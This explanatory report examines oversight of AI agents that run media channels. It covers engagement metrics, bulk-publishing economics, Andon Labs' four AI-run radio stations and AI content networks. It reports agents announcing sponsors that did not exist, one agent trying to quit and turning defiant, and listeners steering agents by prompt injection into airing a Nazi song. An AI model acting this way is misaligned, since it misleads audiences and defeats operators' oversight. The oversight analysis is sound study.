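# Oversight of AI agents that run media channels and optimise for platform metrics

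## How an AI agent runs a media channel

A media channel is a steady supply of programmes under one name, such as a YouTube channel, a podcast, a radio station or a social media account. Running one involves picking subjects, writing and recording, publishing, checking audience figures and deciding what to do next. Software can now do all of this. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal over many steps, calling on tools such as a search engine, a voice generator or an upload service. A *channel agent* is an AI agent that chooses topics, makes content, publishes it and adjusts to audience figures, with little or no human approval of individual items.

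The *operator* is the person or company that sets up the agent, owns its accounts and receives its income. The *developer* supplies the model, the generation tools or the agent software. The *platform*, such as YouTube, hosts and recommends the content and often pays for it. Overseeing a channel agent means that at least one of these parties can find out what it is doing and change it. How well each can do so depends on how the content is produced.

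### One video, from trend to revised plan

A hypothetical YouTube channel named Lost Harbours publishes short videos about shipwrecks and abandoned ports. Its operator has given an AI agent access to the channel, a few dollars a day and a single instruction, to increase watch time. The agent could follow the same timetable as a real program. *YouTube Automation Agent*, by the pseudonymous programmer darkzOGx, describes free software that generates new content at 6 a.m., checks its publishing queue every 15 minutes, collects audience figures at 9 a.m., runs optimisation tasks at 10 p.m. and reviews its strategy once a week.

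At six, the agent reads its memory file, which holds notes from earlier sessions, and requests trend data through YouTube's Data API, which programs use instead of the website. YouTube's chart of popular videos is little help for videos about shipwrecks, because it has covered only music, films and games since July 2025. Figures for rival channels' videos are more useful, and programs have been able to fetch them in batches since June 2026. The agent uses these figures to decide which subjects are rising. It leaves a log of its requests and a saved table of the figures.

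To choose a topic, the agent reads its shortlist, the week's news and the history of its own videos, and picks a shipwreck that a storm has just uncovered on a beach. It records the choice in its plan, usually with a sentence or two of reasons. The model generates these reasons the same way it generates any other text, and they may not describe what led to the choice.

To write the script, the agent reads what it can find about the wreck and decides which claims to include and how to open. The opening matters a lot for watch time because, as YouTube tells creators, viewers decide in the first few seconds whether to stay. The prompts and drafts stay on the operator's machine, along with any citations the operator asked for.

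Producing the voice and pictures leaves the most complete record. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of agents that make films, lists the working files: scripts, shot specifications, reusable reference images, candidate takes and an editing timeline. A change to one file affects the others, so a new picture of the ship's captain may alter several shots. *WeVisCut* (2026) describes an agent that turns a fixed narration script into a finished video. One component reads the state of the project and selects tools, another supplies structured content such as the shot plan, and a third inspects the results and requests repairs. The system outputs the video and a record of every tool call and its result. An investigator could use such a record to trace a fabricated photograph of the wreck to the request that produced it.

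Next the agent reads the finished script and the titles of successful rivals, then chooses a title and thumbnail. YouTube encourages some reworking of titles. In its example, "In-depth analysis of economics in the coffee market" becomes a question about why your coffee is so expensive. The discarded variants are worth keeping because they show a reviewer how far the final title has drifted from the script.

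At upload, the agent reads the platform's requirements and fills in the title, description, visibility and publication time. It also sets a yes-or-no field that declares whether the video contains realistic altered or synthetic content, so software makes a disclosure decision on the operator's behalf. Both the operator's log and the platform's systems then hold a record of the upload. As an early check, YouTube keeps uploads private if they come from a program whose API registration has not passed an audit. A newcomer who follows darkzOGx's setup steps creates a new registration, so the sample setting that makes every video public would have no effect until YouTube approved that registration.

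In *I Let AI Agents Run My YouTube Channel for 6 Weeks*, Wu (2026) gave two agents access to a medical history channel and found that viewing data arrived 72 hours or more after a video was published, when the platform's initial push was already over. By then, a channel that publishes one video a day has released at least three more, and one that publishes a hundred a day has released at least three hundred.

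Finally, the agent compares the new figures with its old plan and saves a revised plan to memory. Wu's case shows how thin the evidence for a revision can be. The channel moved towards longer videos after one 75-second video collected 474 minutes of watch time, far more than any 30-second one. But that video had 571 views, and a longer video collects more minutes from each viewer who finishes it. Wu also says the agent proposed a different mix of subjects because Japanese history had a like rate of 1.41%, against 4.94% for medical pioneers. The higher figure matches the like rate of the channel's most-viewed video alone, which had 38 likes from 769 views.

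### Degrees of automation

Wu's title is slightly overstated. The agents research, produce, upload and analyse, but Wu approves or rejects each idea and reviews each video before it goes public. The system therefore falls just short of the definition of a channel agent given above.

Shimabukuro (2026) describes a scale of automation for radio. The lowest level is scheduled playout, in which software plays recorded material by fixed rules and people have made every decision beforehand. At the next level, a human editor uses AI tools. DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes a podcast tool that lets the user compile and edit the news, then assembles the programme and reads it in a synthetic or cloned voice. This level is already common; YouTube (2026) counted more than a million channels a day using its AI creation tools in December 2025. At a higher level, an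 AI presenter fills whole programmes while people still edit the words. The highest level is an agent with authority over topics, publishing and money, as in an experiment by the research company Andon Labs, which gave four AI models a radio station each.

The scale is useful, but an operator can also give an agent authority over some tasks and not others. An operator can let an agent choose topics but keep the decision to publish, or let it publish freely but give it no access to a bank account. Wu's agents have a large say in strategy but none in the final decision to publish, which puts them somewhere between the top two levels of the scale.

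### AI-made and agent-run

People can run a channel even when its voices and pictures are synthetic. Radio Tel Aviv's presenter Odelia AI is an example. Marchiano, in *The Story of Radio Tel Aviv's Odelia AI*, calls her Israel's first autonomous radio host, on air from two to four every afternoon, but the workflow Marchiano describes is not autonomous. Google's Gemini drafts the script, a person reviews and edits it, a commercial voice generator speaks it, and a local model refines the sound.

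An agent can also run a channel on which every word and image in the clips comes from people. Suppose the family of a retired lecturer gives an agent four hundred hours of old recordings. The agent picks passages, cuts them, writes titles, publishes five clips a day and favours whatever keeps viewers watching longest. The editing part of this already exists, since *WeVisCut* can work from a fixed narration and existing footage.

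The two properties call for different notices. A *content label* discloses that someone made or altered a particular item with AI, while an *account label* discloses that software runs the account, whatever it posts. Odelia needs a content label, the lecture channel needs an account label, and Lost Harbours needs both. YouTube's synthetic-content field is a content label, so "no" could be a truthful answer for every upload to the lecture channel, and viewers would not learn that an agent runs it.

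### From audience figures to recommendation

An *engagement metric* is a platform's measure of audience behaviour. On YouTube, an *impression* is one showing of a video's thumbnail, and *click-through rate* is the share of impressions that lead somebody to watch. *Watch time* is the total time that viewers spend on a video, and *average view duration* is the average time watched per view. The subscriber count is the number of people who follow the channel.

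Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a *view* at the first frame, even when a video autoplays as someone scrolls past (YouTube, 2026). An *engaged view* requires the viewer to click or to stay past the initial seconds. In a sample of 84.2 million views, engaged views of podcast episodes trailed counted views by 36 points, according to *Podtrac says YouTube's new view count overstates podcast attention by 36%* (Rijo, 2026). An operator who tells an agent to maximise views is now partly asking it to maximise autoplays.

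Click-through rate can also mislead an agent by falling while views rise. YouTube's *Decoding CTR & impressions in your Analytics* gives the example of a video that starts with 10,000 impressions, mostly among loyal fans, and a rate of 9%. A week later it has 100,000 impressions and a rate of 3.5%. An agent that tracked only the rate would record a failure, even though views had risen from about 900 to about 3,500.

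These counts feed the recommendation system, which matches videos to each viewer's history and tastes. YouTube sorts a video's own signals into appeal (whether people click on it or dismiss it), engagement (how long they watch) and satisfaction (likes, dislikes and survey answers). YouTube names the signals but doesn't give their weights, so an agent has to learn what works by trial and error.

An agent also risks little by experimenting. YouTube tells creators that it judges each video on fresh data, so one failure need not hold back the next. It adds that frequent uploads that do not appeal to viewers can hurt a channel's overall performance over time. That risk is the main deterrent to bulk publishing within the recommendation system itself, and an operator can reduce it by spreading videos over several channels. darkzOGx tells users they can run multiple copies of the program with different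 settings.

### Why bulk publishing can pay

A channel's advertising income per view is easy to calculate. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives the example of a video with 5,000 views, 1,500 of which included ads. Advertisers paid $7 for 2,000 ad showings in total, or $3.50 per thousand. YouTube passes on 55% of net revenue from ads on a standard video's page, so the channel would receive about $3.85, or 77 cents per thousand views. (Short vertical videos, called Shorts, earn 45% of a share in a common pool, and the size of that share depends on engaged views.) Real rates vary with the season, country and subject, so the 77 cents is only illustrative.

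darkzOGx puts the cost of a video at 10 to 30 cents. That estimate dates from 2025 and covers a language model and thumbnail images, so generated film footage would add to it. At 20 cents, a video recovers its cost after about 260 views. A video that costs $200 in wages needs 260,000.

Suppose Lost Harbours publishes 100 videos, and 99 get 100 views each while one gets 100,000. The 109,900 views bring in about $85 and production costs $20, so the channel makes $65. With a human crew at $200 a video, it would lose more than $19,900 on the same views. Each failed video costs the agent's operator about 12 cents after revenue, and a hit brings in $77, so another attempt is worth making if its chance of success is better than roughly one in 600. The operator therefore has little reason to spend time choosing a good subject. The podcast company Inception Point AI has built a business on this kind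 of arithmetic.

Low production costs reduce what an operator loses if a channel fails, but they don't guarantee an audience. To earn money through YouTube's revenue-sharing programme, the operator must first qualify. The Shorts route requires 1,000 subscribers and 10 million public views within 90 days, and only engaged views count. Wu's channel had 29 subscribers and 30,170 views after 52 videos in six weeks, a pace of about 65,000 views in 90 days. Well-documented successes are also scarce. darkzOGx advertises a fully automated children's channel earning $5,000 a month, but doesn't name the channel or give any evidence for the claim.

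### What each party can see, and where it can act

The developer sees the prompts and tool calls that pass through its own service. For Lost Harbours, one company may see the script, another the voice and a third the pictures, and none of them may see the whole channel. A schoolteacher's request for a shipwreck script looks much the same as one from somebody with three hundred accounts, unless the number of requests reveals the difference. darkzOGx's program also supports models that run on the operator's own computer, in which case no model developer sees anything.

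The operator sees the agent's goal, budget, memory file, drafts and income, as well as any other channels the operator runs. Nobody else can readily compare the agent's instructions with what it published. The only audience data the operator gets are the figures the platform releases, which arrive late.

The platform sees every upload, the account and software registration behind it, the payment details of channels that earn money, and the audience's response in more detail than it shares. YouTube's *How engagement metrics are counted* describes systems that check whether views, likes and subscriptions come from people or programs, and that may freeze or change a count during the check. The platform cannot see the instruction to increase watch time, or whether anyone watched the shipwreck video before it was published. It has to infer both from signs such as how often videos are uploaded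 and how similar they are.

Oversight can therefore enter the cycle at several points, and different parties control them. The operator can choose a better goal, which can have large effects because optimising a metric can change the content itself. The developer can restrict the agent's tools, keep records, or embed *provenance data*, machine-readable information about how a file was made. Before the agent uploads a finished video, the operator can install a *review gate*, a point that no item passes without approval. At upload, the platform can require a declaration or set a limit; YouTube's *Videos* documentation for programmers gives a default of 100 upload calls a day. Afterwards, the platform can label the video, recommend it less, withhold its income or remove the account. A review gate can stop a false story about the wreck before anyone sees it, but only if the operator wants one.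 The platform can withhold income even from operators who would never install a gate, but by then the audience has watched the video.

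## What happened when four AI agents ran radio stations

The fullest public account of AI agents running media channels comes from Andon Labs' radio experiment, Andon FM. The San Francisco company tests AI models by giving them real businesses, and had already let agents run vending machines, a shop and a café. In December 2025 it started four internet stations and left the agents broadcasting day and night, and nobody approved what they said before it went out.

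Anthropic's Claude ran a station called Thinking Frequencies, OpenAI's GPT ran OpenAIR, Google's Gemini ran Backlink Broadcast, and xAI's Grok ran Grok and Roll Radio. According to Andon Labs' *We let four AIs run radio stations. Here's what happened* (2026), each agent started with $20, enough to buy a few songs, and the same instruction: "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit". The prompt also included the sentence "As far as you know, you will broadcast forever."

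The agents could search for and buy songs, arrange a schedule, keep the queue of music and speech full, search the web for news, answer listeners on X and by telephone, and check their finances and audience figures. A voice generator read out what they wrote. Profit was the only measure of success in the instruction, and an agent with $20 and no listeners had few ways to make one besides finding a sponsor.

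### Five months with almost no listeners

The stations ran "quietly" for about five months, according to a Business Insider article quoted by SWLing Post (2026). Gemini's station began well. In its first week, the agent introduced the Beatles' "Here Comes the Sun" with the story of George Harrison writing it in Eric Clapton's garden while skipping a meeting.

After 96 hours the agent had begun pairing historical disasters with songs. One segment gave the date, wind speed and storm surge of the 1970 Bhola cyclone in East Pakistan, then said, "They estimate 500,000 people died. 'It's going down, I'm yelling timber.'" It then played "Timber", a party song by Pitbull and Ke$ha. The model's written reasoning, which Andon Labs published, included the line "The theme is trees falling", so the agent chose the song deliberately.

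On 17 December Andon Labs replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and business jargon gradually entered the broadcasts. The agent first said "Stay in the manifest" on 6 January. Four days later it was saying the phrase 80 times a day, and by 14 January 229 times, about once every six minutes. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that the phrase appeared in 99% of broadcasts for 84 consecutive days. By February every segment followed the same template and had one of eight programme names, depending on the time of day. The agent also called its listeners "biological processors". O'Brien's *AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can’t be trusted alone* quotes it telling them about "an absolute digital blockade" when it could no longer pay for music.

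The model running Grok's station did not separate its working notes from the words meant for broadcast, so scraps of mathematical typesetting code went on air, and one segment consisted entirely of the word "post". Later the agent repeated the same weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times. After Andon Labs switched to a newer version, Grok 4.3, in May, only about 3% of 5,404 generated messages contained anything to say aloud. Andon Labs considered those 160 or so messages the most human-sounding the station had produced.

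Claude's station became political while it was running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In January an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement service, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Claude named her on air, condemned the White House and spent the rest of the station's money on protest songs. On 23 January it addressed ICE agents directly. Andon Labs calls the choice of cause "probably arbitrary" and thinks a different week's news would have led to the same escalation over something else.

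The same station also kept returning to unions, strikes and work-life balance, and eventually to its own working hours. In a long broadcast on 4 March it complained of a system "designed to keep me performing", referred listeners to immigration justice organisations and tried to stop broadcasting. Andon Labs sent automated messages of encouragement to keep it going. According to The Decoder, the agent treated these as orders from an authority and its replies became more defiant. This need not mean that the model wanted anything, since its earlier broadcasts about strikes and its instruction to work forever could have prompted it to talk about quitting.

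The links on GPT's station were slow and read more like short stories than radio, and they often mentioned producers and release years. The station named real political figures or bodies 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations passed 100 on several days. Andon Labs also says it had the most varied vocabulary, with 35% of its words distinct, but that ratio falls as a text gets longer, so the comparison is fair only between samples of the same length. The company presented GPT's station as AI radio "when nothing goes wrong", but O'Brien counted all four stations as failures.

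The stations failed as businesses. Gemini's agent sold a month of advertising to a startup for $45, the only real sponsorship any of the four secured, and Grok's agent announced sponsors that did not exist. Barrett Media (2026), which covers the radio trade, put the stations' combined revenue at a few hundred dollars. Andon Labs partly blamed the simple software around the models, and moved the stations to the system that runs its shop and café.

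The stations had hardly any listeners, so audience figures can explain very little of this behaviour, and nobody was rewarding Gemini's agent for its catchphrase. A more probable cause is that an agent reads its earlier output before writing the next segment, which makes it more likely to repeat an established phrase or grievance. Andon FM is therefore much better evidence about agents that nobody corrects than about agents that optimise for a metric.

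### Listening and revenue after the launch

Andon Labs opened the stations to the public in mid-May 2026, and thousands of people tuned in. The results up to 7 July come from a company update that Shimabukuro summarises in an article written with ChatGPT. The four revenues add up to the stated total of about $5,700, and Claude's hours match its stated 41% share of listening. These matches make a copying error less likely, but the counts are still Andon Labs' own. The last column of the table below divides revenue by listening hours.

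| Station | Listening hours | Revenue | Revenue per listening hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | 11,200 | $2,662 | 23.8 cents |
| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | 9,700 | $1,948 | 20.1 cents |
| OpenAIR (GPT) | 4,300 | $586 | 13.6 cents |
| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | 2,400 | $505 | 21.0 cents |
| All four | 27,600 | $5,701 | 20.7 cents |

These are small audiences. Claude's 11,200 listening hours over the 54 days since the launch average out to about nine listeners at any moment, and its revenue averaged $49 a day. The average session lasted 18.5 minutes, which implies about 36,000 sessions. The revenue figures in the table don't subtract what the agents spent on songs or the cost of running the models.

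GPT's station was the best behaved of the four but earned the least per listening hour. Grok's earned about 50% more, although its output deteriorated so badly that Andon Labs eventually paused it. An operator who looked only at the last column would have had no reason to pause Grok and some reason to worry about GPT. However, at GPT's rate, Grok's listening hours would have brought in about $327, only $178 less than they did, and a few generous sponsors could account for that difference.

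More money did not lead to better management. By then the agents could write software, buy advertisements and email people, but they mostly kept buying songs, talking and reacting to listeners. A person told to make a profit would at least have considered whether another song was worth buying for a station with nine listeners, but the agents quickly spent their income on more music and put little into finding a larger audience.

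### How listeners steered the agents

Some of the new listeners came to see what they could make the agents do. This needs no technical skill, because a phone call or a post on X reaches the model as text, alongside the operator's instructions and the station's schedule. The model has to work out how much authority each piece of text carries. In an attack that security researchers call *prompt injection*, an outsider puts an instruction into material that the agent reads, and the agent follows it as though the operator had given it.

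Listeners persuaded Gemini's agent to change languages and, once, to broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it apologised. Grok's agent accepted one dollar from a listener and treated them as a major sponsor, mentioning them 131 times on air. Gemini's agent had charged $45 for a month of sponsorship, or about a dollar for every 16 hours.

The two cases involved different weaknesses. The marching song depended on an agent giving way to a stranger. The dollar sponsor didn't have to deceive anybody, because an agent told to turn a profit should be looking for sponsors. That agent had no sense of what its airtime was worth, and making it more suspicious of callers would not have helped.

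Audiences can also steer an agent without trying to. Claude's agent often acknowledged individual listeners and developed a warmer style, while GPT's engaged with them less and came third in listening time. Shimabukuro worries about what happens when an always-on presenter builds a relationship with one listener over days or weeks. Four stations are too few to show that warmth increased listening time. But an agent that drew that conclusion from its own figures would have a reason to give more attention to whoever called most, including people calling to manipulate it.

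### Which checks would have caught the failures

A person reading each segment before broadcast would have stopped the cyclone and "Timber", along with the segment that consisted of "post". If new music also needed approval, the reviewer could have refused the marching song. But the volume would have made this review difficult. Gemini's agent used its catchphrase 229 times a day, so at one use per segment, a reviewer would have had to read a new script about every six minutes, day and night, for just one of the four stations. Live calls leave even less time, so review before broadcast suits recorded programmes better than stations that take live calls.

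Money is easier to police, because ordinary code can check payments without understanding the broadcast. Software could have blocked any sponsor's name that had no matching payment in the station's account, which would have kept Grok's imaginary sponsors off the air. A minimum price per mention would have stopped the one-dollar sponsor's mentions after the first few. A daily spending cap would have been less effective against Claude's protest songs. It would have slowed the purchases, but each song was a legitimate purchase for a radio station, and the sums were tiny.

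A rule about topics would have been more useful for Claude's station. The counts of political names suggest that a limit of 20 a day could work, since it would never have interrupted GPT's station but would have stopped each of the others on several days. It would also have stopped a station from covering an election properly, so a news channel would need a subtler rule, perhaps one that separates reporting an event from urging listeners to act on it. A ban on politics would also have allowed song introductions about the cyclone. To prevent those, an operator would have had to ban mass death as a subject for song introductions, and few would have thought to do that in advance.

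The remaining failures can't be spotted in any single item. "Stay in the manifest" is harmless when said once, and a reviewer who approved segments one at a time might have approved it every time. The weather message was presumably unobjectionable the first time too. Over about two months, Claude's station moved from naming the victim of a shooting to trying to shut itself down, and no single broadcast marks the point when somebody should have stepped in. The habit of spending all income on songs also shows up only in several weeks of accounts.

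Finding faults like these means reviewing the whole run of output, although the tools can be simple. A program that counted repeated phrases would have flagged Grok's weather message within the hour and Gemini's catchphrase within days of its first appearance. Slow changes of subject are harder to measure, and a person who listened for an hour every week might notice them sooner than a program. Andon Labs had an office radio tuned to the four stations, and the loops still went on for 84 days. But it was running an experiment and may have let them continue to see what would happen, so this is weak evidence that an ordinary operator would miss them. Telling listeners that the voice was synthetic, as Australian stations must now do for regular programmes and news, would not have fixed any of these problems.

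### How much the results can support

Each model ran only one station, so the results show what such agents can do but can't be used to rank their makers. If Andon Labs had started four stations with Claude, one might have taken up a different cause and another might have become a dull jazz channel. Nobody knows how much the four would have differed. The company remarked that Claude's cause was arbitrary, which also suggests that another run might have gone differently.

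The models also changed during the run. Gemini's station used three versions, and its jargon appeared after a switch, so it is hard to tell whether time or the new model caused it. Claude's station moved from Haiku 4.5 to the larger Opus 4.7 in April and has apparently been more stable since. Haiku 4.5 made the protests, but Opus 4.7 was running the station when the listeners arrived, so the most volatile presenter was not the one that won the biggest audience. The software around the models also changed, which makes comparison even harder. Press reports have confused the versions too. The Decoder credits Gemini 3.1 Pro with the promising first week, but according to Andon Labs' dates, that model did not take over until 30 April.

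The audience was also unusual. Many people tuned in because they had read that an AI had tried to quit, and some paid or called to provoke a reaction. Their listening hours are weak evidence of how many people would normally choose such a station. There was no comparison station with a human presenter, the same $20 and the same press coverage. Such a station might have earned as much or more.

Andon Labs gains from attention whichever way its experiments turn out. It sells the idea of companies without people in charge, and its May post invited readers to join a waiting list for a wooden radio that plays the four stations. Speaking about the company's vending machine at Anthropic's office, co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." O'Brien called the radio project a stunt and suspected that surprising failures might be its purpose.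 To its credit, the company published plenty of results unflattering to AI-run business, but it also chose which few minutes of five months' broadcasting to quote. The counts of phrases and political names are therefore more useful than the quotations, though Andon Labs produced the counts too.

Newer models might run a station better. The closest later test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, in which three current models each started five small online businesses. All fifteen lost money. Claude's five made 11 sales in total and lost an average of $203 each, Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256, and GPT's made none and lost an average of $89. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that GPT's model came first because it spent so little. Newer models evidently still have weak commercial judgement, at least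 over a few days. The test was too short to show whether they would also drift on air, since it ended after 77 hours, and at that stage Gemini's first station was still playing classic rock without incident.

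## Commercial networks of automated channels

Andon Labs could keep a failing station on air for months because it was running an experiment, but a network that publishes for advertising money has to earn back what it spends. Since 2025, reporters and researchers have documented several such networks that use AI to publish in bulk. Critics call much of their output *slop*, meaning mass-produced, low-quality AI content. A few of these networks seem to have automated the work almost entirely, but most still need somebody to pick subjects, supervise production or read the scripts aloud.

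### Inception Point AI and its 20 listeners

Inception Point AI has explained its methods in more detail than most. Jeanine Wright, a former chief operating officer of the podcast company Wondery, runs the company. In late 2025, its Quiet Please network published about 3,000 episodes a week with eight employees. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week*, AI models scanned the internet for trends and listed ideas for the staff. An employee picked a topic and one of more than 120 synthetic hosts, and the software generated the episode in about an hour. The whole process, from idea to finished episode, took about a day.

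Some biography shows needed less help from staff. An agent monitored news about people the company already covered and generated new episodes in response. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the agent made an episode about his death, and staff ordered several more when demand rose. Employees listened to the Kirk episodes before release, as they did with anything the company classed as hard news or politics. For other episodes, the company avoided subjects likely to cause trouble and had several language models check the facts.

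Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week* reported that only four people worked on content in September 2025. At 3,000 episodes a week, that is 750 episodes per person, or about three minutes per episode in a 40-hour week. This is enough time to approve a topic, but not to listen to most episodes.

Wright's business case was that an episode cost $1 and made a profit once 20 people listened, figures also reported in Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025). Each listener therefore brought in about 5 cents, or $50 per thousand, which is about 65 times the 77 cents per thousand views in YouTube's example. Podcast ads generally cost more than video ads and an episode can carry several, but $50 is still high, and it is based on the company's figures.

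The $1 per episode can't have included much of the wage bill. At 3,000 episodes a week, it adds up to $156,000 a year, or less than $20,000 for each of the eight employees. If they cost an average of $100,000 each, wages would add about $5 to every episode and raise the break-even point to more than 120 listeners. TheWrap's totals of 12 million downloads and at least 175,000 episodes give an average of 69 downloads per episode, and a few popular episodes probably account for a large share of the downloads. So the company could have made money on an average episode, by its own definition, while losing money overall.

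Quartz put the network at more than 10,000 active shows, but by 29 September 2026 only 300 were left and the company had stopped trying to earn money from them, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). The company now calls itself Liquid Studios and offers to transform existing content. Wright said in an interview that some of the earlier publicity was "a PR strategy to get attention", then told Podnews that the catalogue itself was never a stunt. The figure of 3,000 episodes a week is poor evidence that this business works, because its owner has given it up.

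Wright defended the shows by saying they served audiences too small for anyone else to bother with. That argument is reasonable for a local pollen forecast, which nobody would hire a presenter to read, but less convincing for the shows that Indicator sampled. Its reporter listened to 19 episodes, 202 minutes in all, and heard sudden groans, randomly repeated words and unintelligible sentences between recitals of basic facts. Wright called people who dismissed all AI content as slop "probably lazy luddites". By September 2026 she defined slop as making as much content as possible for as little as possible and keeping the difference, which describes Quiet Please in 2025 quite well.

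The company improved its disclosure during 2025. In September, Podnews found a knitting show, hosted by Lila "Crafty" Walker, with no notice that it was AI-made. By the end of the year, TheWrap reported, every host said at the start of each episode that the show was AI-made, although Apple Podcasts, Spotify and YouTube did not require this.

### Podcast networks with even less human work

Daily News Network published about 11,000 podcast episodes a day in early 2026 across more than 400 feeds with local names, according to Quartz. That is about one every eight seconds, too fast for people to have approved each one. Indicator reported that on 31 January, 17 minutes after Duke University's student newspaper published a profile of a pole vaulter, the network's Durham News Today podcast released an episode that repeated almost all of the profile's facts, often in the same order and sometimes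 in the same words. Indicator found almost 30 more episodes that appeared to borrow in this way. This harms the student reporters, because the network uses their work to compete with them.

A newer example, Beatline Sports, appeared in November 2026. It publishes daily podcasts and blog posts for every team in eight professional leagues, plus two college sports, according to Defector's *There's A New Disruptor Throwing Terrible AI Slop At Sports Fans* (2026). Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) identifies the operator as Ibnul Jaif Farabi, an IT engineer who had earlier copied popular podcasts. Farabi produces over 2,000 episodes a day at an apparent cost of 5 cents each, a twentieth of what Inception Point AI paid a year before. No episode includes a disclosure that AI made it, and Podnews found mispronounced names and factual errors in almost every one.

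Beatline had 158,208 downloads in 30 days, which is fewer than three per episode if it published at full pace throughout. At Inception Point AI's 5 cents per listener, those downloads would have brought in about $7,900 against costs of $3,000, so even this small audience could have been profitable. But since Podnews reported on the copied shows in April, Farabi has been unable to find a podcast host that will sell advertising for him, and he relies on donations. He has kept publishing anyway, probably because making 2,000 episodes a day costs only about $100.

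Farabi says he wants to make a podcast for every sports team in the world, and he told a sports journalist who questioned the project to "compete or perish". Supporters of a small club that no journalist covers might well want a daily show, but they would want it to name the players correctly.

### Two hours a day, plus staff

The income of Adavia Davis's YouTube business is much better documented. *This 22-year-old college dropout* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Fortune saw analytics screenshots and payout records consistent with annual gross revenue of roughly $700,000. Davis runs five active channels and says they need about two hours of oversight a day. The most profitable channel publishes six-hour history documentaries that people play while falling asleep. TubeGen, software built by Davis's business partner, automates nearly every step of production. Claude produces the scripts and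 visuals, and an ElevenLabs voice generator reads the narration. A video can cost as little as $60 to make.

Davis reports about 2 million views a day and $40,000 to $60,000 a month. That is between 67 cents and $1 per thousand views, which is consistent with the 77 cents in YouTube's example. The two-hour figure is more misleading because it covers only Davis's own time. He also spends about $6,500 a month, mostly on small salaried teams that look after the different subjects. At $10 an hour, that would buy more than 20 hours of work a day. Davis has some reason to make the business look easy, since he sells an online course and has promoted TubeGen.

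People also make the editorial decisions. Davis looks for small changes to formats that already work, such as replacing the usual stories read over Minecraft footage with horror stories. He works hard on the first seconds of each video, and told Roytburg, "I do everything in my power to trick watch time." In some compilations he has flashed a spider on screen for a split second so that viewers rewind, and in short clips he has misspelled words so that people stop to correct him.

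An operator might worry about an agent discovering tricks like these, but a person found them without an agent's help. An agent told to increase watch time could copy them from successful videos even if nobody had suggested deception. Davis defends his methods by saying that his rivals were uploading more and that he fell behind while waiting for a human scriptwriter. He also blames platforms for valuing attention above everything else. Competition may explain why he automated the scripts, but it is a weak justification for the spider.

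### News channels with unknown operators

Reporters could ask Inception Point AI and Davis how they worked, but investigators of AI-made news channels usually have only the videos. In March 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab described 26 YouTube channels that published political news in English and Russian. Its report, *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, opens with a video from January that falsely claimed a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. Other videos mixed accurate news summaries with invented attacks. The only disclosure of AI use was YouTube's automatic label on dubbed translations.

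The two billion views include every view since each channel was created, and one channel accounts for more than a billion of them. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that somebody turned several older channels into content farms in 2025. Nobody outside YouTube can tell how many of the views came before then. DFRLab saw advertisements on the videos but could not determine whether the operators received any of the money.

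On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained text from a language model's reply, including its suggestions for further edits. DFRLab reasonably takes this as a sign of minimal human oversight, since nobody seems to have read the descriptions before publication. It is weaker evidence that an agent ran the channel, because chatbots offer further edits in replies meant for a person, and somebody could easily have copied a whole reply into YouTube.

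It is also unclear whether an agent or a person chose the channels' subjects. Several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then moved to Ukraine together, and some later moved to Iran. Eight stopped posting at the same time and then resumed together. This pattern is strong evidence of a common operator and fits DFRLab's suggestion that the operator was testing which conflicts drew the most viewers, but a person tracking view counts in a spreadsheet could have made the same changes as an agent.

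In *The Infinite Slop Machine*, Neylan, Nazari and colleagues encountered the same problem with at least 29 other YouTube accounts, which together posted over 7,300 videos from March to December 2025. Many of the videos still carried the logo of InVideo, a commercial video generator. Some were about invented clashes between Philippine and Malaysian warships, which both navies denied. Each channel generally posted about twice a day, a pace that a few people typing prompts could manage. The researchers could not establish whether the operators wanted money or political influence.

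A similar group of channels targeted American viewers. In January 2026 President Trump shared two clips from a YouTube channel that falsely reported Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. In August, Semafor found more channels with similar stories, including a story about Ford and General Motors closing factories in California, where neither company has had any for decades. A video about the bank Wells Fargo leaving California for Florida got nearly 300,000 views on a channel called New York Reports. The video combined a report about a branch closing in Iowa with another about a new office in Florida.

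Semafor could not identify the operator of New York Reports and got no reply from the channel's email address. YouTube removed the channel and several similar ones for spam after Semafor asked about them. California governor Gavin Newsom's office says that since January YouTube has removed more than 700 accounts that the office helped to identify. That total is a poor guide to the number of automated channels, because the removals went through a programme that protects people from unauthorised use of their faces. Many of the accounts contained AI-made videos, but some may have been run by one person who held a grudge and used a face-swapping tool.

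### Actors reading AI scripts

Another network paid actors to present scripts that appeared to come from language models. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, traced a set of YouTube channels on which these actors appeared as independent commentators and criticised Democratic politicians. Tani connected the channels to Caleb Chan, who calls such presenters "ghost creators" and whose company, Virelox, advertised for them. One listing offered $26 a video. At 77 cents per thousand views, a video would need about 34,000 views to recover the actor's fee, and some videos had more than 400,000.

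Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made videos, found the connections by comparing scripts. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and ten of the channels used the same piece of music. The titles were often less accurate than the videos. One title described New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, as panicking over hotel closures, but the script contradicted this.

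The network had well over 45 million views. At YouTube's illustrative rate, these would earn about $35,000, although Tani thinks an audience of that size can earn a small company tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. That would require much higher advertising rates, which are possible with American viewers. Chan has claimed that his wider business gets billions of views a month, but nobody has confirmed this.

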